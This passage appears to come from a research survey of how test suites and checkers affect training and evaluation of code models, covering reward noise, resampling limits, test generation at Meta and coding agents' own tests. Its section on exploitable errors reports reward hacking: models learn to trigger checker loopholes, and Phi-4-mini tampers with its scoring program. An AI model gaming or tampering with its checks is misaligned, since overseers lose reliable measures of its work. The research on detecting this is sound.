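When 20% of groups have their results reversed, the average still points in the right direction but at 60% of its normal strength, and at 50% it falls to zero. Reversing the results of individual programs instead of whole groups did more damage, because it changed how programs compared with others in the same group. Reversing the results of just 10% of programs lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4.

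In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad and colleagues compared false accepts with false rejects. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, introducing random errors of both kinds, and ran each setting five times. They described each setting by *J*, the share of correct programs accepted minus the share of wrong programs accepted. For example, rejecting 60% of correct programs and accepting 10% of wrong ones gives a *J* of 0.3, and so does rejecting 10% of correct programs and accepting 60% of wrong ones.

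According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model solved 20.8% of new problems after training without errors. When *J* was 0.3, it solved 16.0% if most errors were false rejects and 14.6% if most were false accepts, so false accepts did somewhat more harm in this experiment. The model learned nothing when *J* was zero, and its performance collapsed when *J* was negative, meaning that wrong programs passed more often than correct ones.

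Random errors are a poor model of a gap in a test suite. The suite accepts the same wrong programs every time, so the error never averages out. Plesner and colleagues note that their experiments did not cover such persistent gaps.

### Errors that a model can exploit

A false accept is most dangerous when the model can learn to cause it. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, separate from TestSuiteBench, in which the checker for arithmetic problems accepted wrong answers that had a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", the share of problems the model solved correctly fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after normal training. When it was the opening word "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. When the checker made the error only half of the time the feature appeared, the model did not exploit it.

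A model that can change the program that scores it poses an equally serious problem. In an experiment by Wu and Tang that the survey also covers, Phi-4-mini ended up tampering with the scoring program in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of problems. Denying the model access to the scoring program would have prevented this, whereas better test inputs would not have.

Plesner and colleagues saw a milder version when they had a language model predict the test results instead of running the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score on the real tests peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 87.1. Both judges recognised over 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Each judge was used in only one run, so the experiment doesn't establish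 that the model had learned to fool the smaller judge.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. This would explain how a model can tolerate 20% random errors yet fail completely because of one reliable loophole. Ordinary gaps in tests, like those Zhang studied, seem to fall between these cases. Such gaps reward the same mistakes every time, but the mistakes did not spread, at least in small models and short training runs.

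### The ceiling on repeated sampling

Tests can also improve results without any training. A developer can have a model write many programs and keep the first one that passes. If the tests never accept a wrong program, more attempts can only help. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that wrong programs that pass the tests limit how accurate this method can get, however many attempts the model makes.

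Suppose each attempt is correct and passes with probability *p*, and is wrong but passes with probability *q*. The search ends at the first pass, whichever kind it is. The chance that this program is correct is therefore

*p* / (*p* + *q*).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. If *p* is 1% and *q* is 4%, the first passing program is correct one time in five. The table shows the results for different attempt limits.

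| Maximum attempts | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Finds no passing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 32.1% | 59.9% |
| 100 | 19.9% | 79.5% | 0.6% |

The tests in this example are not especially weak. If they never reject a correct program, 99% of attempts are wrong and only 4% wrongly pass, so the tests catch about 96% of wrong programs. They would have to catch about 99.9% for the first passing program to be correct nine times in ten.

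False rejects also lower the ceiling, unless the tests accept no wrong programs. If the suite rejected half of the correct programs, *p* would fall to 0.5% and the first passing program would be correct only 11% of the time.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the limit of test-based selection by selecting programs with the original HumanEval and MBPP tests and judging them with the extended ones. Among programs that passed the original tests, a larger share were wrong when they came from weaker models. In some cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts would still have done worse than GPT-4o with a single attempt.

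More attempts can even reduce the value of the results if wrong programs do harm. Suppose there are 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. On an easy problem, each attempt is correct 80% of the time and never wrongly passes. On a hard one, each attempt is correct 1% of the time and wrongly passes 4% of the time, as above. If a correct program earns one point and a wrong one that passes loses one point, the expected total is 38.5 points with one attempt per problem and 45.3 with up to three. It then falls to 38.0 with up to ten attempts and 20.2 with up to a hundred. The model has solved nearly all of the easy problems after three attempts, and most of the programs that pass after that are wrong answers to hard ones.

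Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. For some models the share of wrong programs rose slowly with more attempts, so higher limits made sense when the penalty was small. People wrote all of these tests. Stroebl and colleagues left open how model-written tests would change the results, but suggested they could make the problem worse by adding false rejects.

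Gupta and Joshi mention a later theoretical result about checkers whose strictness can vary. With many attempts, the ceiling on performance depends on how many correct programs the checker still accepts when it is strict enough to reject almost all wrong ones. This ceiling cannot be predicted from measurements made with only a few attempts.

### Choosing by agreement

The ceiling applies to a developer who takes the first passing program. A developer who compares the outputs of the passing programs can do better. In the example above, suppose the wrong programs that pass have 40 different faults, each appearing in 0.1% of attempts. The correct programs, at 1% of attempts, are then the largest group that give the same outputs. This method fails if the wrong programs all share one fault, because they then outnumber the correct ones by four to one.

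*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) was an early method of this kind. A model writes both the programs and the tests, and CodeT groups programs that pass the same tests. A group scores higher if it contains more programs and they pass more tests.

For example, suppose a model writes ten versions of the largest-sum function and nine tests. Eight tests are correct but include no all-negative list, and the ninth wrongly expects 0 on [-5, -2]. Correct programs pass eight tests, while faulty ones that start at 0 pass all nine, so choosing a program that passes the most tests would give a faulty one. If each group is instead scored by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass, six correct programs score 48 and four faulty ones score 36, so a correct program is chosen. With four correct programs and six faulty ones, the scores are 32 and 54, and a faulty program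 is chosen.

Improving the tester is another option. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced CURE, which trains a model to write programs and tests together. As the tester improves, it can catch more of the coder's mistakes, which become subtler as the coder improves. But training them together doesn't automatically remove errors they share.

### Searching for tests that separate the candidates

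*AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the tests harder while the model is still looking for a solution. One agent writes candidate programs, and a second looks for inputs that make the candidates give different outputs. The same language model then reads the problem statement and decides which output is correct, or discards the input if it is illegal or ambiguous.

Each accepted input becomes a new test. Candidates that fail it lose credit, which steers the search away from the reasoning that produced them. Later candidates must pass the test to stay in the pool. At the end, the system chooses the candidate that passes the most public tests and uses the new tests to break ties.

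With Qwen3-4B, AdverMCTS solved 49.7% of 300 problems from APPS and 38.0% of 300 from TACO. The best of the other search methods solved 43.7% and 35.0%, and a single attempt solved 25.7% and 21.0%. These scores depend on the datasets' own hidden tests, and the AlphaCode audit found that the APPS tests accept many wrong programs.

Li and colleagues also measured how well the new tests worked on programs that had already passed the public ones. The new tests rejected 165 of 291 wrong programs (56.7%) and 16.1% of the correct ones, so passing them roughly doubled the odds that a program was correct. The figures imply that the share of correct programs in this group rose from about 48% to 65%, which means about a third of the surviving programs were still wrong.

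The choice of oracle greatly affected AdverMCTS's results. On TACO, 79.9% of the new tests were valid when the model chose the expected outputs by reading the problem statement, but only 37.9% were valid when a majority vote of the candidates supplied them. With voting, the system's score on APPS fell to 43.7%, no better than the best of the other search methods. Voting was far more reliable in Xie and colleagues' check on Codeforces problems, but AdverMCTS needs an expected output only when its candidates disagree, and voting is least reliable on those inputs.

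Showing the attacking agent the candidate programs also raised the score on APPS, from 46.0% without them to 49.7%. But the agent gets no credit for an input on which every candidate gives the same wrong answer. For example, if they all start the running best at 0, they all wrongly return 0 on [-5, -2].

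## Reports from software companies and open-source projects

A company that tests its own software has no list of known faults to check its tests against. It can count the tests its engineers keep and the real faults they confirm, and measure the time they spend, but it cannot count the faults that every test missed. Company reports can therefore show whether generated tests are useful and how much of engineers' time they take, but not what share of faults they detect. Few reports compare the results with similar work done without the tool, and the people who write them usually built the tool.

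### Tests that Meta's engineers accepted

Meta's own staff have published the most detailed figures. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, which adds to the tests that engineers have already written for the Instagram and Facebook apps. The tool keeps a new test only if it compiles, passes five times in a row and runs at least one line that the existing tests miss.

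Only 1,321 of 32,531 attempts (4%) in late 2023 met all three conditions. The tool then proposed the new tests to engineers as code changes.

| Deployment | Changes proposed | Accepted | Rejected | Withdrawn or not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, November 2023 | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Instagram, December 2023 | 42 | 36 | 4 | 2 |
| Facebook, December 2023 | 280 | 144 | 64 | 72 |

Alshahwan and colleagues report an overall acceptance rate of 73%, which seems to leave out changes nobody reviewed. Engineers accepted 58% of all 339 proposals.

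An accepted test may add very little. In the first deployment, one test covered 1,326 additional lines, but the median was 2.5. Two tests passed TestGen-LLM's filters but checked nothing, so engineers rejected them. The tool also discarded every failing test, so, like other tools that do this, it could not report a bug already in the code. Alshahwan and colleagues do not say how many faults the accepted tests later caught.

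A year later, Meta tried a tool called ACH, which targets a particular kind of fault rather than coverage. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, gave a language model examples of past privacy bugs and had it plant similar ones in the code. When the existing tests missed a planted bug, the model tried to write a test that caught it and passed on the original code. ACH was applied to 10,795 classes and produced 571 tests and 4,660 mutants (versions of the code with a planted bug) that seemed to change the program's behaviour. Nearly half the tests (277) ran no new lines of code, so TestGen-LLM would have discarded them.

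ACH's tests detected about 15% of the mutants (simulated faults), compared with 2.4% for TestGen-LLM's. This comparison favours ACH, which generated its tests to catch those mutants. Because the faults were simulated, the result doesn't show how many real privacy bugs the tests would catch.

Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests. They accepted 73% but judged only 36% to be possibly or definitely relevant to privacy, so they often accepted tests for other reasons, such as covering an unusual case. The Messenger team accepted 90% and the WhatsApp team 56%, even though the WhatsApp engineers rated slightly more of their tests as relevant. Foster and colleagues suspect a difference in team culture, which would mean that acceptance rates depend partly on the reviewers.

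### Tests that are meant to fail

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls regression tests like these, which pass on the current code, hardening tests. A catching test instead fails on a newly proposed change to reveal a fault before the change goes into the product.

If a developer edits the correct largest-sum function so that the running best starts at 0, a test that expects -2 on [-5, -2] will pass on the old version and fail on the new one. The failure reveals a bug if the edit was a mistake, but it is a false alarm if the developer now wants to allow empty runs, because 0 is then the right answer. Only someone who knows the purpose of the edit can tell whether the failure is a bug.

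In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of writing such tests for Meta's large backend systems, focusing on changes that another tool had flagged as risky. They counted a test as a candidate catch if it passed on the old version of the code and failed on the new one.

| Source of the tests | Tests | Candidate catches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
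| Hardening tests that had failed on the new version | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% |
| TestGen-LLM, run on the old version | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% |
| The same, keeping only tests that add coverage | 1,440 | 14 | about 1% |
| ACH, run on the old version | 754 | 6 | 0.8% |
| A model that treats the change itself as a fault | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% |
| A model that works out the purpose of the change and its risks | 811 | 52 | 6.4% |

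In the last method, which did best, the model infers what the developer wants to achieve and lists ways the attempt could go wrong. It then plants each fault in the old version and writes a test to catch it. Becker and colleagues report that the two methods that read the change produced about four times as many candidates per test as hardening did, but only about twice as many as TestGen-LLM without its coverage requirement.

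Most candidates were false alarms. Some tests depended on details that a developer may freely change, such as how often one function calls another. Others used faulty mocks, which are simple stand-ins for other parts of the system. The team examined 600 candidates by hand and found that having language models discard the least promising ones could cut this work by about 70%.

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether a change in behaviour was intended. Eight of the messages revealed real faults, four of which would have caused serious failures in production. The other 33 were false alarms, despite the screening. With so few messages, the long-run share that reveal real faults could plausibly be from 10% to 34%.

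Engineers could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes at most. At five minutes each, all 33 would have taken less than three hours, which is little time to spend on preventing four serious failures. But this estimate leaves out the computing and the time Meta's staff spent on screening, neither of which Becker and colleagues report. They also don't know how many faults in the risky changes escaped every test. Dividing the eight faults by the 22,126 tests in the table would not give a meaningful success rate, because the team ran most of the comparison after it had sent the messages.

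### Bugs in Python packages

Catching tests compare two versions of a program, so they cannot find a fault present in both. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that looks for faults in existing code. The agent reads a package's code and documentation, infers rules that the code should follow, and writes property-based tests, which check those rules on many generated inputs. When a test fails, the agent checks whether the fault is in the code or the test, and files a report only if it concludes that the code is wrong. The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude, and three of the paper's four authors are affiliated with Anthropic.

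The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 to examine 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports. The researchers had the model score the reports, then reviewed a random 50 from the top 80%. They judged 56% to be valid and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. The true share of valid reports could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%, and the two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed their verdicts. Under a stricter scoring scheme, 18 of the 21 reports with full marks were valid and 17 were worth reporting.

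Running the agent cost $5.56 per report, which Maaz and colleagues convert to $9.93 per valid bug. That figure assumes the lowest-scoring fifth of reports are as likely to be valid as the rest. If none of that fifth were valid, the cost would be about $12 per valid bug and $22 per bug worth reporting. Human review adds far more to the cost. In a second round of the project, described in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues paid three experts to check the most serious reports, which took an average of an hour per bug.

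The researchers picked five particularly interesting bugs from the first round and reported them to the packages' maintainers, who accepted fixes for three. One was in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work. Its function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, although the distribution has only positive values. The agent found the bug by checking the sign of the results, but the fix it proposed was wrong, and the researchers had to write another. Another of the three bugs was in a function that should split a dictionary into pieces but kept returning the first piece. The agent noticed because the pieces did not add up to the original.

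A fourth fix was still undecided when the researchers published their results. In the fifth case, the agent had required a function that calculates the date of Easter to return a Sunday. The maintainers replied that the other dates were intended, because the function supports more than one calendar. An agent can therefore choose a rule that sounds obvious but misunderstands the code's purpose. The researchers chose these five reports because they were interesting, so the acceptance of three fixes is little evidence about the other 979 reports.

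### Tests that coding agents write for themselves

Coding agents often write their own tests while fixing a bug or adding a feature. In open-source projects, those may be the only tests that run the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 4,882 changes that agents proposed to such projects. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines the agents changed in Java and only 27.0% in Python.

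It is less clear whether the agents' own tests improve the result. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four of them.

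| Model | Added instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write a new test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write a new test file | 371 | 366 | -3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no new test files | 317 | 304 | -49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no new test files | 300 | 291 | -32.9% |

All four differences in issues solved are small enough to be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't prove that the tests are useless. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Agents told to write no new test files could still run the project's existing tests, and Gemini 3 Pro started writing tests on only 37% of the issues when asked.

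Many of these files also barely tested the code. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote such files, it averaged about 20 statements per issue that printed a value and five that checked one. A printed value exposes a fault only if the model identifies the value as wrong.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, told agents not to run any tests or project code while working on 200 issues from two versions of SWE-bench. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 solved an average of 68.5% of the issues under this rule and 69.75% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens when told not to run code.

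Between 81% and 100% of these two agents' failed fixes had passed the agents' own checks. This is partly expected, because an agent usually revises its work until the checks pass, so most of the remaining wrong fixes are ones the checks missed. Still, a final pass is very weak evidence that a fix is correct. Even if every correct fix passed, a pass would multiply the odds by at most about 1.2.

Both experiments used SWE-bench. Its official tests have known flaws, and some models have memorized the original fixes. A model that has memorized a fix gains little from testing it. Lin and colleagues found that the agents seldom wrote identical fixes with and without running code, which suggests that they were not simply reproducing memorized fixes. Tests may still help more on unfamiliar code.

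One experiment found signs that telling a model to write tests first can do harm. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) told a small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, to write tests before fixing each of 100 issues. It solved 31 issues with or without this instruction, but the share of previously passing tests that its changes broke rose from 6.08% to 9.94%. When the researchers also gave the model a list of existing tests related to the code it was changing, the share fell to 1.82% and the model solved 29 issues. The researchers had built the tool that produced the list.

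A few changes account for most of the apparent harm. Under the test-first instruction, five changes broke every relevant test in their projects, and four of those five produced 683 of the 799 failures. The share of changes that broke at least one test rose only slightly, from 30.2% to 33.3%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that writing tests first causes harm, but it shows no sign of a benefit either.

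Agents' own tests also seem to miss mistakes in longer projects. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in two to ten stages, each extending the agent's earlier code. Most of the researchers work at Tencent, whose own model was among those tested. The agents could test their work but never saw the results of the hidden tests. They passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of the features. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error, and its tests rarely covered earlier stages.

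Coding agents' use of mocks may contribute to the problem. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that agents are especially likely to add mocks to real projects. Tests with mocks are easier to write, but they can pass even if the real parts don't work together.

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote their own version of Make, a tool that builds software from source code, without being able to run or inspect the original. The new program passed every test the agents had written, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. Attempts to build other software exposed missing features, and the agents needed about another week of programming and debugging.
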